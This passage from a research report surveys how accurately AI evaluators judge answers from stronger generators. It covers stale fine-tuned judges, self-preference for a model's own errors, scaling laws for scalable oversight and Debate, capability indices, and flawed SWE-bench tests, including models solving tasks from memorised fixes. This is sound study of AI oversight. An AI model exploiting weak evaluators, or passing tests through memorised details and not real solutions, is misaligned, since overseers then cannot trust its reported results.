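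The rule that every generator must have failed on every problem causes more trouble, because each stronger generator shrinks the shared set and so changes the old scores. One way around this is to compare only neighbouring generations, on the problems that both sometimes fail. The changes between generations could then be added up, though each would be measured on a somewhat different set of problems.

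A similar table spanning several model generations already exists for a different task, detecting machine-written text. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) tested 15 models as detectors of text written by the same 15 models, with 1,000 human texts for comparison. Most of the newest detectors rarely mistook human text for machine text or the reverse, but three of them, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did worse than the rest. Recognising machine-written text is a different skill from judging correctness, so these results are weak evidence about evaluation in general. But they show that the design works with recent models, and that newer models are not always better at a given kind of judging.

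### How trained evaluators age

The models in the first experiment had no special training as evaluators, but many developers train their evaluators on answers from the generators available at the time. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to these evaluators when stronger generators arrive.

The experiments used two collections of questions with known answers: DeepScaleR, which has 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 fields. Nine generators answered each question 20 times. On DeepScaleR, the generators fell into two clear groups, with four weaker ones right 17% to 26% of the time and five stronger ones right 42% to 50% of the time. The weaker group represented today's generators, and the stronger group represented future ones.

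As on JudgeBench, each response pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer from the same generator. The weaker and stronger test sets covered the same questions. The researchers then trained three evaluators, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, once on the weaker generators' answers and once on the stronger generators' answers. No evaluator trained on its own answers. For each pair, GPT-4o had written several explanations with verdicts, and the researchers tried three ways of learning from them:

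- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the evaluator to imitate explanations that reached the right verdict.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** trains it to favour explanations that reached the right verdict over ones that reached the wrong verdict.
- **SFT+DPO** combines the two.

The following figures are the consistent accuracy of DPO-trained Mistral-24B on DeepScaleR problems not used in training.

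| Mistral-24B as evaluator | Weaker generators' answers | Stronger generators' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.75% | 38.03% |
| Trained on weaker generators' answers | 68.56% | 65.36% |
| Trained on stronger generators' answers | 66.30% | 69.73% |

Singh and colleagues define four measures, each the difference between two cells in the lower two rows. FutureProof is the accuracy of the evaluator trained on weaker answers when tested on stronger answers, minus its accuracy on weaker ones. A negative value means the evaluator does worse on the new generators. RefreshAdvantage is the gain in accuracy on stronger answers from retraining, calculated as the accuracy of the evaluator trained on stronger answers minus that of the one trained on weaker answers.

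The other two measures involve the weaker answers from old generators, which still matter for comparing new models with old ones. BackCompatibility compares the two evaluators in the same way on these answers, so a negative value means that the retrained evaluator judges them less accurately than its predecessor. CompatibilityShift is the retrained evaluator's accuracy on weaker answers minus its accuracy on stronger ones.

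| Measure | Mistral-24B with DPO, DeepScaleR | Range on DeepScaleR | Range on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | 65.36 − 68.56 = −3.20 | −6.2 to −0.9 | −1.8 to −0.1 |
| RefreshAdvantage | 69.73 − 65.36 = +4.37 | +0.3 to +7.6 | +1.3 to +4.4 |
| BackCompatibility | 66.30 − 68.56 = −2.26 | −3.3 to +2.1 | −0.2 to +1.4 |
| CompatibilityShift | 66.30 − 69.73 = −3.43 | −3.4 to +1.9 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

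The ranges cover nine combinations of evaluator and training method on DeepScaleR and six on MMLU-Pro, where the published results omit Llama-3.1-8B. In all 15 cases, the evaluator trained on weaker answers did worse on stronger ones, and retraining helped. The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge than on long reasoning. Each test set has 2,500 pairs, so a difference between two sets has a sampling error of about ±2.6 points. Chance could explain some of the smaller losses, but it is unlikely to explain losses in all 15 cases.

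Two of the paper's more specific claims do not match its accuracy table. According to the text, the largest gain from retraining was 7.6 points, for Mistral-24B with DPO, so larger evaluators benefit more from DPO. In the table, Ministral-8B with SFT+DPO made the 7.6-point gain. With DPO alone, Mistral-24B gained 4.4 points and Ministral-8B gained 4.3. According to the abstract, DPO-trained evaluators also consistently improve on older answers after retraining. On DeepScaleR, two of the three improved, each by less than a point, while Mistral-24B lost 2.3 points.

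### Harder answers or outdated training?

An evaluator trained on old answers could do worse on new ones for two reasons. The new answers may be harder to judge, as in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, or they may differ from the answers the evaluator learned from. FutureProof combines the two. The results for untrained evaluators suggest that the first reason matters, because these evaluators have no training that could become outdated. Before training, the three models scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on stronger answers than on weaker ones on DeepScaleR. The trained models had a similar average drop of 3.6 points.

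On DeepScaleR, evaluators trained on stronger answers did better on stronger answers than on weaker ones in eight of nine cases, by 1.6 points on average over all nine. If stronger answers were simply harder, these evaluators should have done worse on them too. Averaging this +1.6 with the −3.6 for evaluators trained on weaker answers gives −1.0, a rough estimate of how much harder stronger answers are for trained evaluators in general. The other 2.6 points of the 3.6-point loss would then come from outdated training.

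The estimated added difficulty is about 3.5 points without training and 1.0 with it, perhaps because training teaches evaluators to handle part of the difficulty. The untrained scores are also less informative, since the two smaller models scored only 28% and 29% on stronger answers, close to the 25% expected from guessing. An unchanged evaluator does worse both because the answers are harder and because its training is outdated, and retraining fixes only the outdated training. A series that tracks only unchanged evaluators would therefore overstate how far evaluation is falling behind in practice, while one that tracks only retrained evaluators would leave out the effect on users who don't update theirs.

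Evaluation kept up in this experiment if the retrained evaluator was at least as accurate on stronger answers as the old evaluator was on weaker ones. Singh and colleagues did not name this comparison, which is between same-generation accuracy at two successive dates. For Mistral-24B with DPO, same-generation accuracy rose from 68.56% to 69.73%. Across the nine cases on DeepScaleR, the change ranged from −3.9 to +4.1 points and averaged +0.5. On MMLU-Pro, all six cases improved, by 0.2 to 3.4 points. Retraining thus roughly made up for the stronger generators, even though the evaluators were built on the same underlying models as before, whereas a developer would usually start from a newer and better model.

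This result warrants caution because retraining an evaluator takes both a capable teacher and reliable labels for the new generators' answers. In this experiment, GPT-4o wrote the explanations for both rounds of training, and the researchers knew the correct answer to every question. They kept only pairs for which GPT-4o had produced at least one right and one wrong verdict. Labels are hardest to get for problems that only the newest generators can solve.

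Singh and colleagues also took the three evaluators trained on weaker answers with DPO and, instead of training new ones, trained them for one more round on stronger answers. FutureProof improved for all three, for example from −3.2 to −0.8 for Mistral-24B. But Mistral-24B's accuracy on stronger answers rose by only 0.7 points, while its accuracy on weaker answers fell by 1.7. Ministral-8B's score improved only because its accuracy on weaker answers fell. Singh and colleagues conclude in the text that retraining from scratch then offers little further benefit for these two models, but in their accuracy table, evaluators trained from scratch were still 3.7 to 4.3 points better on stronger answers in all three cases. A series should therefore include the accuracies themselves, because a difference between two scores can improve when the higher one falls.

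Familiar questions had a larger effect than familiar generators. After training on stronger answers with DPO, Mistral-24B scored 79.12% on new answers to questions from its training set and 69.73% on answers to new questions. Before training, its scores on the two sets were almost the same. Most of the other evaluators also did worse on new questions. If a series reused its questions and developers trained evaluators on them, scores could rise by more than a new generation of generators changes them. New answers to old questions would not prevent this, so the questions also need to be new or secret.

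### How far the results apply to newer models

Both experiments used small or old models. The strongest generator in the first had 32 billion parameters, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. None of the evaluators could run code or look anything up. The two papers also share five of their six authors, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

Strength is also an imperfect substitute for time. Singh and colleagues date the nine generators in the second experiment between June 2024 and March 2025, and the release dates of the weaker and stronger groups overlap. Ministral-8B, in the weaker group, came out in October 2024, a month after Qwen2.5-7B, in the stronger group. The results therefore can't be converted into points lost per year. They also come from questions with a short final answer, where a response with faulty reasoning counts as correct if it reaches the right result.

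No study from 2026 appears to have repeated either experiment with that year's leading models as both generators and evaluators. *Beyond Solving* covers more models, 37 on nine benchmarks, and examines the effects of model family and later training stages. The closest test with stronger generators is by Zhu and colleagues, who compared three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with four much larger ones: Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4. Three small commercial models judged the answers, first without an explanation and then with one. To allow for difficulty, the researchers gave equal weight to four groups of answers, sorted by whether the answer was right and whether the evaluators had judged it correctly without the explanation. The most accurate models' explanations tended to help least on wrong answers, which fits the results of Zhou and colleagues. But the generators'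 errors could come from different problems, and the evaluators were much weaker than the best available.

Zhu and colleagues also found that a generator's errors can become harder to catch even when its size stays the same. They tested Tulu3.1-8B at successive stages of training, using wrong answers to grade-school math problems that evaluators had accepted without seeing an explanation. After supervised fine-tuning, evaluators rejected 72% of these answers once they saw the explanations. After the next stage, which trained the model on preferences between answers, they rejected 60%. The researchers suspect that this stage makes wrong answers read more smoothly. If so, part of what looks like an effect of capability comes from how developers train models to write, and two equally capable generators could differ in how easy their errors are to catch.

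Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested three models on fake citations produced in different ways. All three had the most trouble detecting those written by GPT-5.1, but each caught at least 91.7% of the citations that researchers had designed to fool them. Because the test used only one generator, it can't show whether stronger generators write more convincing fakes. It does suggest that errors made up by researchers are a poor substitute for a generator's own.

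Some evaluators reject valid work more often than they miss errors. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, write programs that check whether an AI agent has completed a task. Each model's programs rejected most invalid solutions (79.2% to 96.3%) but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. A checking program has to allow for every acceptable solution, and one that is too narrow rejects those its writer didn't anticipate. These results compare evaluators, so they don't contradict the finding that stronger generators' errors are harder to detect. But they do mean that the true negative rate measured on written answers is weak evidence about evaluators that work in other ways.

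An evaluator's prompt can matter almost as much as the choice of model. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small open models missed more errors than leading ones, by 13.3 percentage points on average, while their rates of false alarms differed by only 1.1 points. With a varied set of prompts, the small models identified errors reliably. One prompt brought missed errors close to zero for most models, but they may have been rejecting most proofs. In a table of evaluators and generators, each combination of model, prompt and tools should therefore count as a separate evaluator with its own row.

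Asking the same evaluator several times is a weaker remedy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 83% of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers. If an answer had to pass five independent readings, 39% of the wrong answers would still pass (0.83 to the fifth power). Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, notes that the readings are not independent, because the errors that pass the first reading are the ones most likely to pass again. With a correlation of 0.3 between two verdicts on the same error, a value Han uses as an illustration, the paper's formula puts the share that passes at 58%. Extra readings would also reject more correct answers. Han concludes that a different kind of evaluator, such as one from another model family or one that uses tools, helps more than extra readings by the same one, and that researchers must measure the correlation on the generator's own errors.

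## Scoring evaluators relative to model capability

The significance of a five-point drop in evaluators' accuracy on the newest answers depends on how much generators improved over the same period. Researchers have taken capability into account in two ways. One compares an evaluator's choices with the best choices available among the same answers. The other compares how fast evaluation and generation skills rise with general capability. Both make scores easier to compare across model generations, but both require choosing a scale, and that choice can make an apparent decline look like an improvement.

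### The generation-verification gap

When a generator has tried a question several times, an evaluator can pick out the good answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measure an evaluator by how much this raises accuracy. They define the generation-verification gap as

gap = accuracy of the answers the evaluator keeps − accuracy of all the answers.

In their example, a model answers a question about babysitting pay five times and gets it right three times, an accuracy of 60%. The evaluator keeps two of the correct answers and one incorrect answer, so the answers it keeps are 66.7% accurate. The gap is 66.7 − 60 = 6.7 points. An evaluator that chose at random would have a gap of zero on average, and a negative gap means the kept answers are less accurate than the full set.

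The size of the gap depends on the generator as well as the evaluator. If a generator is right 99% of the time, its accuracy can rise by at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the generator's error rate on that question, then averages over questions. In the babysitting example, the relative gap is 6.7 / 40, or about 17%.

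The two versions of the gap showed different trends in Song and colleagues' experiments. Four Qwen-2 models, with 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, answered grade-school mathematics problems and scored their own answers from 1 to 10. Filtering by these scores raised accuracy by 0.6, 2.8, 2.0 and 2.3 points respectively, so size made little difference beyond the smallest model. The relative gap, however, rose steadily with training compute. Song and colleagues found this contrast in several model families, but only with some scoring methods.

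They also varied the generator and the evaluator separately, as in a table of evaluators and generators. The largest Qwen-2 model raised accuracy by 21.6 points when it filtered the smallest model's answers and by 2.3 points when it filtered its own. Weak answers leave more room for improvement, and their errors are easier to spot, as Zhou and colleagues found, so the ratio of the two gains doesn't measure how much better the largest model is at judging the smallest model's answers than its own.

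### Headroom on competition problems

Dividing by the distance to 100% sets an unreachable target when none of the attempts is correct, because an evaluator can't pick a correct answer that isn't there. Headroom uses a ceiling that an evaluator could reach. It is the gap between a generator's average accuracy on one attempt and the accuracy that perfect selection among several attempts would give. The share of headroom recovered is then

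share = (accuracy after selection − average accuracy) / (accuracy with perfect selection − average accuracy).

Random selection recovers 0% on average, and perfect selection recovers 100%.

*The Self-Verification Cliff* (Jain, 2026) measured this on 86 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are all integers, so software can grade them exactly. Two models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash, attempted each problem eight times and then chose among their own answers. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer on 54.7% of the problems but selected a correct one on only 41.9%. Jain reports that it recovered 36% of its headroom, which implies an average accuracy *b* of about 34.7%, since (41.9 − *b*) / (54.7 − *b*) = 0.36.

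| GPT-5.4-mini on 86 AIME problems | Result |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy on one attempt (implied) | 34.7% |
| Accuracy after selection | 41.9% |
| Accuracy with perfect selection | 54.7% |
| Gain from selection | 7.2 points |
| Shortfall from perfect selection | 12.8 points |
| Headroom | 20.0 points |
| Share of headroom recovered | 36% |

Song and colleagues use "gap" to mean the gain (7.2 points), which is larger for a better evaluator, while Jain uses it to mean the shortfall (12.8 points), which is larger for a worse one. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses the gain and selects by majority vote, taking the most common answer among the attempts. The vote beat the average attempt on three of the paper's test sets. Jain found that majority voting did not fix selection on the AIME problems, where the models' attempts gave many different answers.

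Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43% of its headroom. Jain reports that the stronger generator had the larger shortfall and concludes that the problem grows with capability. The abstract does not name the stronger generator, and the published figures fit either model. The shortfall is the headroom times the share not recovered, so Gemini's shortfall exceeds 12.8 points only if its headroom exceeds about 22.5 points.

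Suppose Gemini averaged 45% and perfect selection would have given 69% (both numbers are invented). Its headroom would be 24 points, of which it would recover 10.3, leaving a shortfall of 13.7. Gemini would then be the stronger generator, and its self-selection would look worse than GPT-5.4-mini's when measured by shortfall but better when measured by share of headroom recovered. If Gemini's headroom was below 22.5 points, GPT-5.4-mini was the stronger generator and selected less well on both measures.

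The difference between 36% and 43% is too small to support either reading. Twenty points of headroom on 86 problems is about 17 problems, and one more correct choice would have raised GPT-5.4-mini's share to 42%. Jain's result on outside evaluators also rests on few problems. Selection improved by 3.5 points (three problems) with a stronger model from another family as the evaluator, and worsened by 2.3 points (two problems) with a weaker one. An outside evaluator plausibly has to be at least as capable as the generator to help, but five problems are weak evidence for this.

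The choice of scale matters more over several generations. On a fixed set of problems, the shortfall shrinks when the generator solves nearly everything, even if the evaluator performs badly. If a later model averaged 96%, perfect selection gave 99% and actual selection gave 96.5%, the shortfall would be only 2.5 points, but the model would have recovered just 17% of its headroom. The shortfall shows how often a correct answer was available but not selected, while the share of headroom recovered is more useful for judging the evaluator, although it becomes very noisy when little headroom remains. Readers could calculate both if a series published all three accuracies.

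It would also have to keep the number of attempts constant, because a share measured with eight attempts is not comparable with one measured with 64. A problem that a generator solves 5% of the time has a 34% chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts and a 96% chance in 64. More attempts therefore add headroom on hard problems, where the evaluator has to find one or two correct answers among dozens of wrong ones.

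### Models accept their own errors more readily

In Jain's main test each model judged its own answers, so some of the shortfall may come from models being especially bad at spotting their own mistakes. Pandit and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in other models' solutions. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors seem to be hard for other evaluators to catch too. Simply comparing how well a model catches its own errors and those of other models would wrongly attribute that difficulty to self-favouritism.

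Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, separated the two effects. Six small open models answered questions about medical images from five datasets, and on average they accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. Each model then judged all 20,394 wrong answers from all six, with the author's identity hidden, for a total of 122,364 judgments. Because every answer was wrong, every acceptance was a mistake. The researchers fitted this equation:

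log-odds of acceptance = evaluator + generator + dataset + own-error effect.

The odds are the chance of accepting an answer divided by the chance of rejecting it, and the log-odds are their logarithm. The evaluator term accounts for models that accept almost anything, and the generator term accounts for errors that fool every evaluator. The own-error effect has a separate value for each evaluator and applies only when that evaluator judges its own answer. The full equation is a mixed-effects model, which combines these fixed terms with random variation between questions, between individual answers, and in how each evaluator handles each question. Without the random terms, six judgments of one answer would count as six independent pieces of evidence.

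All six models accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors, with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those odds ratios, an evaluator that accepts half of other models' errors would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

One likely reason is that a model repeats its mistakes. When Jin and colleagues had the models solve the questions again without seeing the wrong answer, the models gave the same answer or a compatible one 79% of the time. Zhou and colleagues often observed evaluators checking an answer against their own solution, and an evaluator that does this will accept an error it would have made itself.

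The effect may also be part of a general preference models have for their own work. In a smaller test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, all six models favoured their own answers in both groups. The preference was on average 7.1 points stronger for incorrect answers (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). Most of that average comes from Gemma-4, which had a difference of 26 points. The other five models averaged 3.3 points, and two of them had a stronger preference for correct answers. The evidence that models accept their own errors more often is therefore much better than the evidence that their preference for their own answers is stronger when those answers are wrong.

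These results come from small models and medical images, so the effect may differ in size for leading models on mathematics or code. It still matters for a series because the best generator at a given date may also be the best evaluator, in which case same-generation accuracy would include the own-error effect. Also publishing the score of the best evaluator from another developer would show whether the effect is large enough to worry about.

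### Two Elo scores for each model

Headroom describes how well one evaluator handles one generator's answers. To tell whether general progress favours generators or evaluators, researchers need to know how skill in each role depends on capability. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies this by treating oversight as a game between two models, one overseeing the other.

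They rated the models with Elo scores, which come from chess and predict how often one player beats another. Each model gets two scores, one for each role, since a model may be better at one than the other. The researchers have every overseer play every opponent and fit the scores to the results. In this report's terms, the evaluator's chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((G − E) / 400)),

where E is the evaluator's score in its role and G is the generator's score in its role. If the scores are equal, the evaluator succeeds half the time. A lead of 100 points gives it 64%, and a lead of 400 gives it 91%.

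Engels and colleagues then relate each score to the model's general capability, measured by its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They fit a line with three parts. The score is flat for models too weak to play the game at all, then rises in a straight line as general capability increases, and becomes flat again once models play as well as the game allows.

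A simple counting game shows all three parts. Players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The player who starts can always win by saying 1 and then bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21. Engels and colleagues asked models to write programs that play the game and played them against each other. Weak models wrote programs that were about equally bad, middling models wrote better ones as their general capability increased, and the strongest models found the winning strategy, so further capability didn't help. Some weaker models deviated from the line, possibly because votes on Chatbot Arena reflect people's preferences as well as a model's capability.

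The slope of the middle part is the number of points a model gains in a role for each point of general capability. Suppose the slope is 0.5 for evaluators and 0.8 for generators, and that an evaluator succeeds half the time against some generator. If both gain 100 points of general capability, the evaluator gains 50 points in its role and the generator gains 80. The evaluator is now 30 points behind, and its success rate is

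1 / (1 + 10^(30/400)) = 45.7%.

After 400 points of general progress by both, the evaluator would be 120 points behind, with a success rate of 33.4%. To stay at 50%, it would need 160 points of general progress for every 100 by the generator. Developers could also make up the 30 points it loses per 100 points of shared progress by giving it special training or tools. With equal slopes, the success rate would stay the same however capable both became.

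The slopes were more favourable in Debate, a game in which two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds and a third model, the judge, acts as the evaluator by reading the transcript and picking a side. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, judges improved with general capability while the debaters' score stayed flat. Engels and colleagues expected the flat score because the two debaters work against each other. The pattern was similar on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth, neither judges nor debaters improved much.

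The judge was unreliable despite the favourable slopes. Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how often a model could successfully oversee one that is 400 points stronger in general capability, either directly or through a chain of intermediate models that each oversee the next. With the best number of steps, the estimated success rate for Debate is 51.7%, barely above the 50% that a judge would get by picking sides at random.

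The formula's success rate approaches zero as the evaluator falls further behind, but an evaluator that guesses between two responses is still right about half the time when it sees each pair once. One solution is to apply the formula only to the part above chance, with P = 0.5 + 0.5 / (1 + 10^((G − E) / 400)). In the example with slopes of 0.5 and 0.8, accuracy would then fall from 75% to 72.8%. This drop is half as large as under the original formula, although the evaluator has fallen just as far behind.

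The slopes depend on what developers train models to do. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to produce better answers did not improve its ability to check them to the same extent, while training it to check its answers improved the answers about as much as ordinary training did. If developers trained models more for evaluation, the evaluators' slope could rise in a way that past data would not predict.

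### How a capability index works

A slope is only as meaningful as the scale of general capability on the horizontal axis. A capability index builds such a scale from benchmark results. The difficulty is that new models rarely take the old tests, and old models would fail the new ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solve this by estimating the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together:

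expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point.

An invented example shows how the method can compare two models that have no test in common:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | not tested |
| Model B | 90% | 20% |
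| Model C | not tested | 60% |

If the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and both slopes are 1, the log-odds of a score equal capability minus difficulty, so A's capability is 1.4 and B's is 2.2. B also took the hard benchmark, and its 20% there corresponds to log-odds of −1.4, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3.6. C's 60% on the hard benchmark corresponds to 0.4, so its capability is 4.0.

Ho and colleagues applied this to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and chose the values that best reproduced them. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains an updated index, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in its *Methodology*.

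Two of Epoch AI's benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty but different slopes. A model needs to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but about 13 on ARC-AGI. Tests of evaluators probably differ in slope too, so a ten-point gain in score on one may represent far more progress than the same gain on another.

With an index in place of votes, a series could estimate both slopes directly from evaluators' verdicts. For wrong answers, it might fit

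log-odds of rejection = a + b × evaluator's index − c × generator's index.

This proposed equation combines the approaches of Engels and colleagues and Jin and colleagues. If b is smaller than c, evaluators fall behind when both sides improve equally. Suppose b is 0.06, c is 0.08 and both sides gain 14 points, the best models' yearly gain after September 2024 according to Epoch AI. The log-odds would then fall by 0.28, so an evaluator that used to reject 80% of wrong answers would reject 75%. Correct answers need a second equation of the same kind. An own-error term would keep self-judgments from distorting b and c.

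Estimating a change in such slopes takes a lot of data. Ho and colleagues tested whether their index could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. On simulated data with no acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. Four or five generations of evaluators would provide few data points to support a claim that evaluation had started to fall behind faster.

### Where an index can mislead

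A single number can describe much of what a model can do, but not everything. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 across 15 benchmarks. But Ho and colleagues found that Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their index scores predict, and worse on one that involves images. If a Claude model then judged programs better than its score predicted, the reason might be its skill at programming rather than any special skill at evaluation.

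An index for coding alone wouldn't solve this if it were built like the indices Epoch AI publishes for particular fields. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns that these indices can't show whether one field is progressing faster than another over the long term, because the method scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. In each field, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. An evaluation index built this way would make evaluators appear to keep pace with general capability even if they had barely improved.

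Epoch AI notes that each new batch of results can also shift the index scores of old models, so researchers should record which version of the index a series uses. Developers can also tune models to well-known benchmarks, which can inflate their scores. A generator with an inflated score would make evaluators look better than they are, because its answers would be easier to judge than expected for its score. If the evaluator's own score were inflated, it would seem to perform below its level.

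Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems. It measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training, and it needs no benchmarks, graders or votes. But it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, about 0.876 compared with 0.902, so it ranks as the stronger model by loss. On the capability index that the paper uses, o3 is well ahead, 149 to 137. If evaluators made more mistakes on o3's answers than on GPT-4.5's, stronger generators would seem harder to judge by the index but easier to judge by loss. Companies also measure loss with their own code, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

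Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units like degrees Celsius, which represent the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. One index point may represent a small advance at one level and a large one at another. The numerical value of a slope therefore means little, since stretching part of the scale would change it. Comparing the slopes of evaluators and generators is safer. If both are plotted on the same horizontal scale, stretching it changes both slopes at a given level by the same factor, so the steeper one remains steeper. This no longer holds if a new scale also changes the order of the models, as switching to loss does for GPT-4.5 and o3.

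Circularity is a more practical danger. Some measures of capability depend on human votes or AI evaluators, whose reliability the series is supposed to test. If a new generator makes subtle mistakes that these graders miss, its capability score will be too high. The evaluators in the series may miss the same mistakes, and their low accuracy will then look like the normal result of judging a much stronger generator. Conversely, if graders can no longer tell which of two strong generators is better, measured capability stops rising even if generators are still improving, and evaluators seem to get worse at judging generators of the same capability.

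This problem could affect the results of Engels and colleagues because they measure general capability by human votes. Epoch AI leaves vote-based ratings out of its index, though for the technical reason that it needs scores between 0 and 1. Most of the 38 benchmarks in the study by Ho and colleagues have fixed answers or automatic tests. At least two probably rely on AI evaluators: a story-writing test scored with a rubric, and DeepResearch Bench, which checks whether reports cite their sources accurately. Refitting the index without them would show whether they affect the result.

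An index can also overlap with the test of evaluators. The benchmarks used by Ho and colleagues include LiveBench, which supplied the mathematics and logic problems for JudgeBench. Learning to solve those problems would raise a model's scores on both the index and JudgeBench, even if its skill at judging other answers stayed the same. A series can avoid both problems if its index uses only benchmarks that software can grade and its questions for evaluators come from other sources. Any errors in the answer keys and tests would still affect the index.

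## Software tests as the source of correct labels

On programming tasks, software tests usually supply the labels, so errors in the tests distort a measurement of evaluators more than a capability index. An evaluator that correctly disagrees with a faulty test is marked wrong. As a generator improves, false labels make up a growing share of its supposed errors, so an unchanged evaluator can seem to get much worse.

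### How tests label a program

Each problem in SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark from 2023, began as a report of a fault or a missing feature in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A developer then changed the code to resolve the report and added tests for the change. The generator gets the report and the old code, but not the tests, and writes its own code changes, called a patch. Two groups of tests then run on the patched code. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass after the developer's fix. Tests in the second group pass both before and after that fix, so a failure there means the patch broke something else. A patch gets the label "correct" if it passes every test and "incorrect" otherwise.

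Once a developer has written the tests, researchers can label every later generator's patches by running those tests, without an expert reading the patches.

However, developers write such tests to check one particular change, not to separate all correct patches from all incorrect ones. Benchmark makers usually confirm only that the old code fails the tests and that the developer's own change, the reference patch, passes them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that this doesn't show that every correct patch passes or that every incorrect one fails.

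A test rejects correct patches when it requires something that isn't in the issue report. One SWE-bench task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the issue report, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails.

Incorrect patches can pass when the tests leave out cases. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem in which the code must convert a database password to text before sending it to another program. The tests tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Incorrect patches can also fix the reported fault but break something else. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), faulty extra changes accounted for 36.4% of the passing patches that were certainly incorrect.

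### OpenAI's two audits

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove bad tests from SWE-bench. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Over the six months to early 2026, the best score on this set rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. Of the 138, 59.4% had material flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details, like the function name above. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. For example, one description covered a single fault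 in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

The 59.4% comes from problems that a strong model often failed, and *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) warns against reading it as a rate for the whole benchmark. It represents 82 of the 138 audited problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and nobody audited the other 362. If no model could pass those 82 honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time, so faulty tests may have caused most of the leading models' remaining failures.

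Some models solved flawed problems, apparently from memory. The projects and their fixes are public, so they end up in training data, which is called contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't specify, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that the parameter was added in a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns per problem. Each of the three could reproduce the reference patch or exact wording from the description for some problems.

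Contamination makes narrow tests a worse source of labels, because they favour correct patches that repeat a memorised detail and reject correct patches that the generator worked out independently. Contamination may also help evaluators. An evaluator that has memorised the developer's fix could score well by approving whatever resembles it, even if it can't find errors in unfamiliar code.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter first screened the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks. In one review of those tasks, AI agents ran tests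 and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final judgment. This largely automated pipeline found 200 broken tasks, 27.4% of the benchmark. In a second review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

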